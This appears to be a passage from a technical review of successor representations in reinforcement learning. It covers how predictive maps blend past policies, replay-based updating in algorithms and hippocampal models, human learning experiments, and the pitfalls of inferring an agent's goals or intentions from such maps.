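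Madarasz and Behrens tested this in a maze where the start and the goal changed every 20 trials. Their agent needed fewer steps in total than one with a single SR. It also beat an agent with four maps that always took the action with the highest value under any of them. That agent did worse when given ten maps, so a lack of maps was not the problem. Their explanation is that it can follow a vaguer, mostly unhelpful map instead of one sharply tuned to a nearby goal.

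Separate maps can predict what the agent would do in each context it has learned, even while it is pursuing something else, but not what it would do in a context it has never met. If the agent misjudges the context, it may use and then update the wrong map.

### Maps that take the policy as an input

One network can also cover a whole family of policies. In universal successor features, the agent describes a task by a vector z and learns

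ψ(s,a,z) = E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_(t+1)) | s, a, π_z ], where π_z(s) = argmax_a ψ(s,a,z)·z.

The features here count from the next state. Given a new reward, the agent fits it as a weighted sum of the features, and the weights become z. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, compare this with forward-backward representations, which do not need features chosen in advance. These factor the future visits under π_z as

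M(s,a,s') ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s') ρ(s'),

where F and B are learned vectors of length d and ρ(s') is the frequency of s' in the data. The policy π_z takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z.

Both methods can learn from a fixed dataset collected by any mix of policies. For each z, the update takes the next action from π_z, so one stored transition can train the predictions for many policies. Touati and colleagues ran tests on 13 tasks with several datasets. They found that, with a good dataset, forward-backward representations reached 85% of the performance of an agent trained on the task's own rewards. Universal successor features performed well with some choices of features and inconsistently with others.

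These maps describe only policies in their family, each of which is greedy for some z. An agent that explores at random or is only half trained may follow a policy outside the family. With vectors of length d, the policies in the family are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional set of rewards. For a reward outside that set, universal successor features may still predict π_z correctly, but π_z may be the wrong policy for the task.

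*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) defines a more general object, a set containing one matrix of successor features for every possible policy, including policies that pick a plan at random at the start and keep to it. The agent can use the set to find the best policy for a new reward, or the range of outcomes it could achieve from a state. But the method needs an accurate model of the environment, and Brantley and colleagues say their implementation does not scale to large, unknown environments.

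### One map for a fixed reference policy

The opposite approach is to give up on tracking the agent's behaviour. Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, compute successor features for a reference policy that never changes, such as a random walk, while the agent itself acts greedily on that policy's values. They choose features φ_i that one step of the reference policy only multiplies by a constant λ_i (these are eigenvectors of its transition matrix). The discounted sum over all future steps is then a geometric series,

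ψ_i = φ_i (1 + γλ_i + γ²λ_i² + …) = φ_i / (1 − γλ_i),

so the agent does not have to learn ψ separately. When the goal moves, it only has to relearn the reward weights.

They tested this in a grid of 84 cells, where the goal alternated between two places every 250,000 steps. Their agents stayed near the maximum return after each change, while two agents that learned with neural networks lost most of their return. They acknowledge that the comparison favours the new method. One version started with features built from a million steps of random walking, and the other could observe exactly which cell it was in, whereas the competitors had to learn from images.

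An agent can also remove its own history from a map by recording whether each transition has ever occurred instead of how often. The version that builds its features during training records transitions between state-action pairs. If it keeps the counts, the reference policy is the agent's exploration policy averaged over training, but only approximately, because the counts of next actions depend on the previous state and action. If it discards the counts, every next action gets equal weight once all the transitions have been seen, and the reference policy is a uniform random walk, except around the goal, where the agent never acts. Discarding the counts gave better results.

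Such a map predicts where a random walker would go, which can be very different from where the agent goes. The agent can still behave optimally, as in the test maze, where acting greedily on the random walk's exact values follows a shortest path to the goal from every cell. With a single positive reward and deterministic moves, the greedy agent reaches the goal from any state where the reference policy could reach it, because each greedy step either reaches the goal or raises the value by a factor of at least 1/γ, and the value cannot grow forever.

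The guarantee fails if the environment also has penalties. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues describe a mouse that has to walk through a narrow corridor with lava on both sides to reach cheese. A random walker would probably step into the lava, so the corridor has a negative value, and the greedy mouse never enters it. The map is correct for the random walk, but the mouse needs a prediction for walking straight, as it would.

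### What can still be wrong

No update can make up for data missing from the buffer. *CoupVisor* (2026) describes the typical failure of learning from a fixed dataset as the learned policy selecting actions that the data never covered. Suppose the fork has a third arm that no past policy entered, and the current policy takes it with probability 0.1. In a state-action table that starts at zero, the row for that action stays at zero, and the fork's predicted visits add up to 9 instead of 10. A neural network would output an estimate with no data behind it. Importance weights do not help, since there are no transitions to weight. Greedy updates are especially vulnerable, because an overestimate for an untried action makes the agent bootstrap from it. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues treat an untried action as one that leaves the agent where it is, which keeps the calculation well defined but is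 an assumption about the environment.

Even with full coverage, a compressed map may be unable to represent the chosen policy's future. The spectral agents keep 128 features for 336 state-action pairs, and forward-backward representations are limited by their dimension d. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how far a policy derived from successor features can fall short of the best one, in terms of the error in those features.

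Learning the features together with the map can fail more completely, leaving a map with no information about any policy. Chua and colleagues show that the standard successor-feature loss is zero if every state has the same feature vector c and every prediction is c/(1 − γ). This is true whichever next action the agent uses in the update. In a simulated environment with two rooms, they found that the successor features of different states became nearly identical under this loss.

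A corrected map still takes time to update fully when the policy changes. In a state-action table, the fork's rows need no relearning, and averaging them with the new action probabilities gives the right prediction immediately. Rows for earlier states still have to be updated through bootstrapping, and a slowly updated target network adds to the delay. But these updates can use old transitions, so the agent does not have to wait for new data to replace the buffer's contents, as it would with an unweighted state-to-state map.

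## Replay and policy change in models of animal prediction

Neuroscientists have proposed that the hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation and memory, holds an SR. The proposal draws largely on place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire in a particular part of the environment, called the cell's place field. The model of Stachenfeld and colleagues has one neuron for each state. Fang, Aronov and colleagues (2023) explain how this model maps onto recordings in *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation*. The activity of all the neurons while the animal is in state s resembles row s of M, and the place field of the neuron for state j resembles column j.

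Column j shows from which states the animal is likely to reach j soon, so the shape of a place field should depend on the policy. In the three-state corridor with γ = 0.5, the column for B is (0.5, 1, 0) if the animal always walks right. B's neuron then fires at half strength in A, before the animal reaches B, and is silent in C. The column is (0, 1, 0.5) if the animal always walks left, and symmetric if it chooses left or right with equal probability at every step. Fang and colleagues note that real place fields gradually skew when an animal keeps moving in one direction. Whether the map would adjust to a change of policy depends on how the hippocampus updates it, and in several models replay contributes to these updates.

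### What animals replay

While an animal rests or sleeps, its place cells fire in rapid sequences that resemble the order in which they fired as it moved around. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann and Cheng, 2023) reviews findings that some of these sequences run forwards and others backwards, and that during waking rest they tend to start from the animal's current position. When experimenters moved the barriers in a maze every day, the sequences matched the new layout.

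Hippocampal replay does more than repeat past experience, however. Animals have replayed shortcuts they had never taken and paths through rewarded areas they had seen but never entered. After one foraging task, the replayed paths spread out like a random walk, although the animals had not moved that way. Rodents also replay places associated with unusually large rewards, according to *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*.

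The effect of replay on a predictive map depends on the update rule as well as the sequence replayed. Suppose an animal has run through a junction to C many times and to D once, and food now appears in D. If the animal replays whole stored runs and learns from what followed, C stays dominant in the map because this replay reinforces past behaviour. If it instead replays the step into the junction and bootstraps from whichever exit now has the higher value, the prediction moves to D. One visit to D is enough, provided the animal remembers where that exit leads.

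### Three algorithms and three kinds of change

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, compared ways of updating an SR. They simulated agents in mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, with γ = 0.95. In each test, the agent learned about a change only at the place where it happened. They then checked whether the agent's values gave the best route from the start, before it had made the journey again.

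SR-TD uses the one-step TD rule, so a state's row changes only when the agent leaves that state. SR-MB ("model-based") stores where each action leads and how often the agent has chosen it, and recomputes M from these records before each decision. SR-Dyna learns a state-action SR and replays stored transitions between decisions. Its replay updates bootstrap from the best next action under the current rewards, like the greedy updates in the previous section.

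SR-MB records choices as a running average in which each new choice gets 10% of the weight. The algorithm therefore computes a step-level blend of past policies, in which old choices at a state lose weight each time the agent visits it. The agent recomputes every row at once, so there is no bootstrapping delay. But in a state the agent no longer visits, old choices keep their weight.

The simplest test was a version of latent learning, in which an animal explores a maze before any reward appears. The agent wandered at random for 25,000 steps. Russek and colleagues then put a reward of 10 in one square and started the agent there 20 times. All three algorithms found the shortest route. Their maps needed no correction, because only the reward weights had changed.

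In the detour test, the agent explored for 10,000 steps and made five runs from the start to a reward. A wall then blocked the shortest route, and the agent made 40 single steps from the square beside the wall. SR-TD corrected the row for that square, but the rows for earlier squares still predicted passing through the wall, so the agent would have walked up to it. SR-MB used the corrected transition in its calculation and found the detour.

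The third test left the maze unchanged but required a new policy. After latent learning, the agent made 20 runs from two alternating starting points to the old reward, R1. A larger reward of 20 then appeared at R2, in a corner the agent had avoided on these runs, and the agent learned about it by starting there. SR-TD and SR-MB both kept heading for R1 from one of the starting points.

SR-MB failed even though it had the layout and both rewards, because in effect it correctly calculated what would happen if the agent kept following its old policy. Under that policy, the agent explored at random 10% of the time, so it took each of the three directions it didn't prefer with a probability of only 0.025. A turn taken that rarely towards a reward of 20 adds about 0.5 to the value of the square before it, far less than the reward of 10 that the agent usually collected.

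SR-Dyna found R2 after replaying 10,000 transitions. The grid has at most 400 state-action pairs and the agent sampled them evenly, so it updated each pair at least 25 times on average. With only ten replays, nearly all the rows of its SR did not change. The table also includes Dyna-Q, which uses the same kind of replay to learn values without an SR.

| Algorithm | New reward | Blocked route | New policy needed |
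|---|---|---|---|
| SR-TD | passes | fails | fails |
| SR-MB | passes | passes | fails |
| SR-Dyna, 10 replays | passes | fails | fails |
| SR-Dyna, 10,000 replays | passes | passes | passes |
| Dyna-Q, 10 replays | fails | fails | fails |
| Dyna-Q, 10,000 replays | passes | passes | passes |

Russek and colleagues report that no choice of parameters rescued SR-TD or SR-MB on the tests they failed.

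SR-Dyna succeeds because bootstrapping spreads the effect of the wall back to earlier squares, and because choosing the best next action makes the map reflect the new policy. If the agent bootstrapped from its recorded next actions instead, more replay would still help with the wall but not with R2, because the map would settle at a blend of past policies that rarely went to R2. SR-Dyna favours recent transitions only among those with the same state and action, which helps it learn that an action has a new outcome but doesn't affect which policy the map describes.

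SR-MB fails because Russek and colleagues assume that one stage in the brain predicts future states and passes its predictions to another stage that learns about rewards. If the prediction stage cannot use reward information, it cannot work out which action would now be best. Ordinary planning with the same knowledge of the maze has no such restriction and passes all three tests. SR-Dyna avoids the restriction because Russek and colleagues assume that both stages can be active during offline replay.

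### How people adapt to the same changes

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a similar test for people. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see shorter sequences that start from the second picture. In one condition the two rewards have swapped, and in the other the third pictures have swapped along with their rewards. Participants then choose between the two first pictures, which they have not seen since the change.

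Participants learn two picture sequences, A1-A2-A3 and B1-B2-B3. If the rewards swap, a participant who has an SR needs to change only the reward weights. If the third pictures swap, the row for A2 changes to predict B3, but the row for A1 still predicts A3 until something updates it. Replaying the step from A1 to A2 and bootstrapping from A2's new row would correct A1's row, while replaying the whole original sequence would strengthen the error. Participants make no choices while they learn these sequences, so this version tests for outdated transitions, not for an outdated policy.

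In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) found that people adapted less well to changes in transitions or policy than to changes in reward. According to Russek and colleagues, this suggests that people rely at least partly on SR-TD, or on SR-Dyna with too little replay.

The ranking fits an outdated map, but an agent using only SR-TD would fail the two harder tests completely, while people only did worse on them. Part of the result may also arise because people learn about transitions more slowly than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes a simulated planner of this kind, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. When a transition changes, such a planner would give the new outcome a weight of only 30% after one observation and 51% after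 two, so it could look inflexible without storing any long-range predictions. This explanation works less well for changes of policy, where the transitions stay the same, so the policy condition is the better test for a map that preserves old habits.

Russek and colleagues cite a study by Simon and Daw in which people chose routes through a changing maze, and SR-TD fitted their choices worse than ordinary planning did. The evidence from animals is harder to interpret because, in several detour experiments, the animals met the barrier on the way from the start and could have relearned the affected rows from direct experience.

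Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, studied replay with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Participants in a two-step task had to combine new information about rewards with what they had learned earlier. They proposed that replay during breaks helps people do this, and that outcomes trigger replay when they are surprisingly good or bad. This resembles prioritised replay. But a change of reward is the one change that SR-TD can handle without replay, so the task is better evidence of how people plan than of how they correct an outdated policy.

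How much an outdated SR impairs performance may also depend on which part of the agent uses it. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* reports simulations in which a reward and a punishment swapped places. The agents had a critic, which estimated values, and an actor, which chose actions, and either could receive an SR as input. The table shows how many of the 500 runs for each combination hit the step limit before the agent reached the reward 20 times after the swap.

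| Critic uses an SR | Actor uses an SR | Runs cut short |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0 |
| no | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 5 |
| no | yes | 148 |

The SR helped the critic adapt but made it harder for the actor to change its policy. One possible reason is that an actor with an SR as input learns similar actions for states with similar predicted futures, so it has to unlearn old preferences in many states at once.

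### Learning a map with spikes

Bono and colleagues show how synapses could learn an SR from both movement and replay. Their model has two layers of neurons, named after the hippocampal areas CA3 and CA1. In most simulations each state has one neuron in each layer, and every CA3 neuron connects to every CA1 neuron. The strength of the connection from the CA3 neuron for s to the CA1 neuron for j stores M(s,j).

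When the agent enters a state, an outside input makes the CA3 neuron for that state fire, followed after a short delay by the CA1 neuron for the same state. The connections between them change through spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Every CA3 spike weakens that neuron's connections in proportion to their strength. A CA1 spike soon after a CA3 spike strengthens the connection between the two neurons, by an amount that decays with the delay between the spikes, with a time constant of 60 milliseconds.

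During movement, the simulated agent spends 100 milliseconds in each state. As it passes from s to s', the CA3 neuron for s' starts to drive the CA1 neurons through its own connections. The CA1 spikes that result come soon after the last spikes from s, so they also strengthen the connections from s to the same CA1 neurons. Row s thus moves towards row s', which is bootstrapping. Bono and colleagues prove that the average change matches TD(λ), with

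γλ = exp(−T/60),

where T is the time per state in milliseconds. At T = 100, γ is 0.89 and λ is 0.21, so the agent relies mostly on bootstrapping.

Because replay takes only about 7 milliseconds per state, the spikes for a whole run fall close enough together to strengthen connections between distant states directly. During replay, γ is still 0.89 but λ is 1, so the synapses perform Monte Carlo learning. The model needs no separate learning mechanism for replay, since the speed of the sequence determines how much the agent bootstraps.

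At first, the replayed sequences followed the agent's own policy. On a track with three states, the agent moved left or right with equal probability, and run i was a replay with probability exp(−i/6). Early replay made learning faster, and later learning from movement kept the final error low. Since the policy never changed, old runs were as good as new ones. If it had changed, replaying old runs would have shifted the successor representation towards that of a trajectory-level mixture of past policies.

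Bono and colleagues then modelled an experiment in which rats received shocks at the dark end of a track. Their simulated track had 21 sections, with a penalty of 2 in section 1. Each time the agent crossed into the dark half at section 11, it replayed a straight run to section 1. The replayed sequence represented the behaviour of a hypothetical agent that always walks towards the shock, rather than the agent's own wandering or the best response to the shock.

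With γ = 0.9, the first visit to section 1 is discounted to 0.35 on a straight run from section 11, but to about 0.009 on average when the agent moves left or right at random. Replay therefore makes the shock look much closer than it is under the agent's actual policy.

With replay, the simulated agent learned to avoid most of the dark half. Without replay, it kept exploring there, even with twice as many ordinary updates. Bono and colleagues conclude that the replayed policy mattered more than the number of updates. Once the agent starts turning back, though, the replays train its map to predict a walk into the shock zone that the agent will no longer take. This incorrect prediction helps the agent avoid the shock zone.

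Fang and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which the synapses store only one-step transitions. Activity circulates through a recurrent network until it settles at

x = (I − γJ)^-1 φ,

where φ marks the current state and J contains the learned transition probabilities, with rows and columns exchanged. The settled activity x is then the current state's row of the SR. Like SR-MB, the network recomputes its predictions from stored transitions, so one corrected transition immediately affects every prediction that depends on it. The network can also change how far ahead it predicts by adjusting γ, without new learning.

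This network can still preserve old policies, because the stored transitions depend on the animal's choices. In the version with an adaptive learning rate, the rate falls as a neuron's past activity accumulates. With the setting used in the simulations, past activity does not fade, and the network approximately averages over all the animal's visits to a state, as a replay buffer that never deleted anything would. The result is a step-level blend of policies, even though the model has no buffer. A lower setting would give recent visits more weight.

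### Does hippocampal activity follow the current policy?

*Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* (Crivelli-Decker, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) cites recordings suggesting that hippocampal place cells fire differently during planning depending on where the animal is about to go. In the paper's own fMRI experiment, 23 people learned two virtual zoos, each with nine animals arranged in a plus shape. Before each trial, they saw a start and a goal and planned a route.

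An SR for one fixed policy has a single row for each starting state, so it should produce similar activity for two routes that begin at the same animal. Instead, activity patterns in the hippocampus were more similar for routes with the same goal than for routes with the same start. The difference was small (d = 0.23, p = 0.03 without correction for multiple comparisons), but it suggests that participants did not use one map averaged over all their goals. They had practised every goal in advance, however, so they could have switched between several learned maps or stored the goal separately. The experiment does not show how quickly a map would change after participants learned a new policy.

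In the place-avoidance experiment that Bono and colleagues modelled, rats mostly stayed in the light half of the track after the shocks. At the boundary with the dark half, their place cells replayed the path to the shock zone. The rats had walked that path before but now avoided it, so the replay matched their past behaviour better than their current policy. The replay may have been useful as a warning. It does not show that their place fields were out of date, because a replayed sequence can represent an option the animal rejects.

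The replays recorded after foraging resemble a random walk, which fits neither the old policy nor a new one. The distance between replayed positions grew with elapsed time raised to a power between 0.45 and 0.53, and the power for a true random walk is 0.5. If the hippocampus used these sequences for plain one-step updates, its map would drift towards the SR of a random walk, however the animal had behaved. With greedy updates, the sequences would mainly affect which states the animal replayed, and the map could still describe a directed policy.

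### The risk of assuming a random walk

Researchers often calculate the SR for an animal that moves at random, which can be sensible. For example, Diekmann and Cheng use a related map, the default representation, to measure how close two places are, because an ordinary SR would distort those distances according to the animal's habits. Assuming random movement is riskier when researchers compare the calculated map with the brain activity or choices of an animal that follows a directed policy. In the corridor, a random walk gives B a symmetric place field, so a neuron that had correctly learned the map for "always right" would appear not to encode an SR.

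The same problem affects behavioural tests. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* uses an SR with a random policy as one of its candidate models of human choice. This SR contains none of a person's old habits, but it can still lead to mistakes. Suppose one door leads to a choice between rewards of 10 and 0, and another to a choice between two rewards of 6. A random policy values the first door at 5 and the second at 6, so it favours the second, although someone who chooses well could get 10 from the first. A person with a stale SR might also choose the second door, but for a different reason.

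A match with the random-walk SR is also ambiguous. Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, study synapses that strengthen when two neurons fire close together, whichever fires first. Their symmetric rule learns the SR of

½(P_forward + P_backward),

where P_backward gives the probability of each preceding state. If an animal always runs clockwise round a ring, the next state is always clockwise and the preceding one is always anticlockwise. The average is a fair coin toss at every step, and the same is true for an animal that always runs anticlockwise. In their simulations, the symmetric rule gave the same map for walks that favoured either direction, while the ordinary rule gave different ones. Place fields that stay the same after an animal reverses direction may therefore reflect a symmetric learning rule,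 not a map that is slow to update.

Keck and colleagues suggest that CA3 may use the symmetric rule and CA1 the ordinary one, which agrees with recordings in which place fields shift less in CA3. In their simulations, the symmetric rule helped agents reach new goals when every move was reversible, but it did worse than the ordinary rule in environments with irreversible moves.

One influential account of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, derives their firing patterns from the eigenvectors of the SR. Keck and colleagues note that this account typically assumes movement that is statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. On a ring where the animal steps clockwise with the same probability everywhere, changing that probability changes the eigenvalues, but the eigenvectors remain the same sine and cosine waves. A good match between these waves and the recorded cells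 would therefore not show which way the animal tended to run, let alone whether the SR was up to date.

Researchers can avoid assuming a policy by using an animal's recorded movements. Fang and colleagues did this with tufted titmice, small birds they recorded as they foraged in an open arena. Their recurrent network reproduced the sizes and numbers of the birds' place fields better than a feedforward network trained by TD learning. The fit changed only slightly as they varied γ, which sets how far ahead the network predicts. Since an SR with γ = 0 does not depend on the policy, these measurements probably contain little information about which policy the birds' maps described.

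## What a blended map says about an agent's expectations

The statement "this agent expects to reach X" can mean at least three things. It can be a forecast that the agent will probably reach X if it keeps following its current policy. It can be an explanation that the agent acted as it did because it predicted X. It can also be a record of how often the agent has reached X from its present state. All three agree if the agent acts on its map and its policy never changes, so they are easy to confuse.

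A map that blends past policies mainly records the agent's past behaviour. With plain one-step updates and uniform replay, it summarises how often the agent chose each action in each state, although it can combine those choices into futures that no policy produced. It works as a forecast only where old choices resemble current ones. Whether the agent bases its choices on the map depends on how it selects actions.

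*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) similarly treats an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes as separate things to explain.

Other methods use a record of the agent's experience to answer questions about the future. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) explains a robot's actions by their probability of success, and calls a probability realistic when it comes directly from the agent's own observations. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent with this kind of memory can answer questions such as how likely it is to reach a goal within eight steps. If the recorded counts go back to early training, the answer averages over policies the agent has since dropped.

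### Maps that the agent does not use

Some agents learn a predictive map only as a side task. Suppose an agent at the fork learns action values by Q-learning and also learns a state-to-state SR from the same replay buffer by plain TD. The right arm contains a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the learned values are 9 for a right turn and 0 for a left turn, so the agent turns right unless it is exploring. Its SR still puts 74% of the visits beyond the fork in the left arm. Deleting the SR would not change the agent's choices, so they cannot be based on it.

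The case is less clear if the map and the policy share a neural network, because learning the map can then change the agent's behaviour. Even so, such a change doesn't mean the agent uses the map's predictions when it acts.

A model trained as a side task can still predict an agent's actions well, even if the agent never uses it to choose them. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to predict an agent's next five moves in the puzzle game Sokoban. For MuZero, which plans with a learned model of its environment, access to the agent's plan raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. Two other agents did not plan with a model, so the researchers trained one alongside each agent and simulated the agent's current policy in it. These simulations gave even better predictions.

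Chung and colleagues found that making the models less accurate generally degraded predictions from plans less than predictions from simulations. They suggest that an agent can still make and follow a plan when its model is wrong about some future states, whereas a simulated agent may behave strangely in states it has never encountered.

### Belief maps

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) designed a side map much more closely connected to the agent's choices. They wanted to explain an action by the outcome the agent intended. Their "belief map" H(s,a) lists the expected discounted visits to every state-action pair after the agent takes a in s. It is a state-action SR, so it predicts the agent's actions in future states as well as the states themselves.

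They argue that an agent has to learn this map during training, because nobody can recover it from the action values afterwards. Their example is an agent that chooses between two routes, each leading to a second choice between rewards of 2 and 1. Without discounting, both routes and the starting state have a value of 2, so the values don't show which route the agent will take.

The same problem arises without a tie, because many futures can add up to the same value. A value of 1 could come from a certain reward of 1 or a 50% chance of 2. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can collect either one distant treasure worth 4 points or four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the routes are worth 3.26 and 3.52. These values are close, and neither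 shows how many rewards to expect or when.

This argument applies only to someone who knows only the values. An observer who also knew the environment could work out the future by following the highest-valued action from each state. In the example with two routes, only the tie at the start would remain unresolved.

Yau and colleagues keep the map and the values in step by updating them together. Whenever the agent updates Q(s,a) by Q-learning, it also makes the change

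H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + η [ 1(s,a) + γH(s',m) − H(s,a) ], where m = argmax_b Q(s',b).

Here 1(s,a) is a table with a one for the current state-action pair and zeros elsewhere. This is a greedy update like the one Madarasz and Behrens use, except that the next action comes from a separate table of values.

Let R list the reward for each state-action pair, and let H(s,a)·R be the sum of the predicted visits to each pair, each multiplied by that pair's reward. The map is consistent with the values if H(s,a)·R = Q(s,a) for every pair. The proof is by induction. If H and Q both start at zero, the equation holds at the start. As with Madarasz and Behrens's map, multiplying the update to H by the rewards gives the Q-learning update, so each update preserves the equation. Yau and colleagues prove the same for Monte Carlo learning and for double Q-learning, which uses two value tables.

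Each entry of H is therefore the weight of that pair's reward in the current value. This is true from the first update, when the values may still be far from correct. The agent uses Q rather than H to choose actions, but H is an exact breakdown of Q. H is much better evidence than the SR at the fork for why the agent prefers one action, because the SR follows a different update rule.

The map can be consistent and still be a poor forecast. If the agent used Monte Carlo updates on old runs, H and Q would both average over past policies, so they would agree perfectly and both be out of date. Q-learning avoids this, but the map can still be wrong when two routes tie. If the updates break the tie at random while the agent always takes the first route, the map divides its predicted visits between the two.

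Yau and colleagues' proofs guarantee that the map matches the values in table-based Q-learning. They state that the proofs also rule out wrongly attributed intentions, but the tie is a counterexample if an intention includes the route the agent will take.

The guarantee also has narrower limits. The reward has to be a fixed function of the state and action, and in blackjack Yau and colleagues had to add four extra states for the possible outcomes to achieve this. If the tables don't start at zero, the difference D = Q − H·R changes with each update by

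D(s,a) ← (1 − η)D(s,a) + ηγD(s',m),

so with γ below 1 it fades only as the agent keeps updating every pair. Neural networks start with random weights, so the induction fails at its first step, and Yau and colleagues offer no guarantee for deep Q-learning.

The size of a full belief map is another obstacle. Their taxi game has 500 states and six actions, so the map covers 3,000 state-action pairs and has nine million entries. They describe the method as best suited to small problems that are easy to visualise. Towers and colleagues note that nobody has shown it to scale to complex environments.

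Towers and colleagues instead split the value by time. Their network predicts the reward at each of the next N steps, plus a remainder for everything later. The agent adds these predictions up to choose an action, so they are the basis for its choices by construction. They show when the agent expects rewards but not which states it expects to visit. The method also requires modifying the agent, so when the researchers retrained existing Atari agents, the explanations applied to the retrained versions.

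### The blackjack agent with too little data

Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained blackjack agent with one trained on a small, fixed replay buffer. The player holds 7, the dealer shows 5, and the player takes another card. The poorly trained agent's belief map differs from simulations of its play. The map gives too much weight to going bust (exceeding 21), and Yau and colleagues conclude that this makes the agent stop taking cards too early.

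A small sample is enough to explain this result, even if the map does not blend past policies. In Yau and colleagues' version of the game, a player who holds 14 and takes another card goes bust with probability 6/13, or 46%. If the buffer contains only five such draws, there is a 14% chance that at least four of them are busts. The agent would then learn a probability of 80% or more, even if a single policy had collected all the data. The greedy update also does not use the stored next choices, through which old policies would normally affect the predictions. Yau and colleagues did not vary which policies filled the buffer, so their example shows the influence of limited data but does not by itself show a mixture of policies.

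### The safe exit

An outdated blend can affect behaviour when the agent does use it to choose. Suppose an agent learns a state-to-state SR by plain uniform replay, computes values with V = Mw, and moves to the neighbouring state with the highest value. From the start it can take a safe exit that pays 0.5 or a route to a second fork. One arm of that fork pays 1 and the other pays 0. Past policies took the good arm 30% of the time. (Discounting makes no difference to the argument, so the figures leave it out.)

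The map assigns the second fork a value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the agent takes the exit. But if the agent were at the fork, it would use the same map to compare an arm worth 1 with an arm worth 0, and it would take the good one every time. The route is therefore worth 1 under the agent's current policy, and the agent loses 0.5 in every episode by taking the exit.

Someone might describe this agent as expecting to fail at the fork. Whether that is true depends on the meaning.

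| Meaning | Claim about the agent | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | It would take the bad arm if it got there | No |
| Basis for its choice | It stays away because it predicts the bad arm 70% of the time | Yes |
| Record | It took the bad arm on 70% of its stored visits | Yes |

The error also sustains itself, because the agent never visits the fork and so never collects the data that would correct the map. Deleting the old transitions doesn't help, because the fork's row then stays at its last value.

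Exploration can break the cycle, but slowly. Suppose the agent takes the route by chance in 5% of episodes and always chooses the good arm when it gets there. Suppose also that the buffer holds 1,000 old visits to the fork and never deletes any. The good arm's share then passes 50% only after 400 new visits, or about 8,000 episodes. An agent with no buffer and a learning rate of 0.1 would need four new visits, or about 80 episodes.

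With greedy state-action updates, the agent would need no new visits. The best action at the fork is worth 1, so each replay of the old step into the fork moves that step's value, which starts at 0.3, closer to 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value passes 0.5 after four replays.

Errors in the other direction are easier to correct. If past policies had taken the good arm 60% of the time, the map would value the fork at 0.6. The agent would take the route, and each new visit would raise the value further. If a map overrates a route, the agent takes it and the poor results lower its value. For an agent that acts on its map, the outdated predictions that last longest should therefore be those that undervalue a route.

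### Mistakes an observer can make

An observer who infers an agent's goal from a blended map may pick one that the agent has abandoned. At the fork, the agent may have switched to the right arm because the reward moved there, but the map still places 74% of the visits beyond the fork in the left arm. An observer who assumes that the agent is heading for the most likely destination on the map would wrongly conclude that its goal is in the left arm.

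The observer may also miss a new goal. Suppose the agent now always goes to a place that its past policies never visited. If the current policy accounts for 5% of the stored visits to the starting state, the map gives the new destination a probability of 5%. An observer who ignores anything below 10% would not notice it.

A blended map can also make an agent that has changed its policy look undecided. At the junction where the old policy always went to C and the current policy always goes to D, the map predicts that the agent will take each exit half the time. An agent that changed its policy once therefore has the same row for that junction as an agent that tosses a coin on every visit.

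Overlapping routes can have other causes. In the taxi game, the agent has to fetch a passenger and then drive to a destination. Early in an episode, the belief maps show several possible routes on top of one another, including the outward and return journeys. The maps narrow to a single path as the taxi approaches its goal. Part of the overlap arises because the map adds up all future visits, whenever they happen, although Yau and colleagues describe the narrowing as the agent's intentions becoming clearer.

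*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) avoids that overlap by predicting the outcome of each future step separately under a stated policy. This would separate the taxi's outward journey from its return, but not two past policies that reached C and D at the same step, so the prediction also has to come from the right policy.

A state can have many predicted visits without being a goal. For a blackjack player holding 10, the belief map for taking another card has one peak at the current hand, because every future trajectory starts there, and another at 20. Yau and colleagues attribute the second peak to the face cards, which all count as 10. Even a player with no goal would reach 20 with probability 4/13 after taking one card.

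Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, deal with this by comparing the current policy with the alternatives. They compute the probability P_π that the policy reaches some event, along with the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy under consideration could achieve. Their measure is

(P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

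A value near 1 is evidence that the agent is trying to bring the event about. If the best and worst policies barely differ, the value supports no conclusion, because the agent has little influence over the outcome.

At the second fork, the safe-exit agent scores 1 for reaching the good arm, but an observer using the probability from the blended map would get 0.3. At the start, the agent takes the exit and so scores 0, which counts as evidence that it is not trying to reach the good arm. This describes its behaviour correctly but doesn't reveal the outdated prediction behind it. When the evidence is unclear, Cano Córdoba and colleagues also examine the agent in similar hypothetical situations, and placing this agent at the fork would reveal the discrepancy between its behaviour and its map. Their method needs a model of the environment, which an observer may not have.

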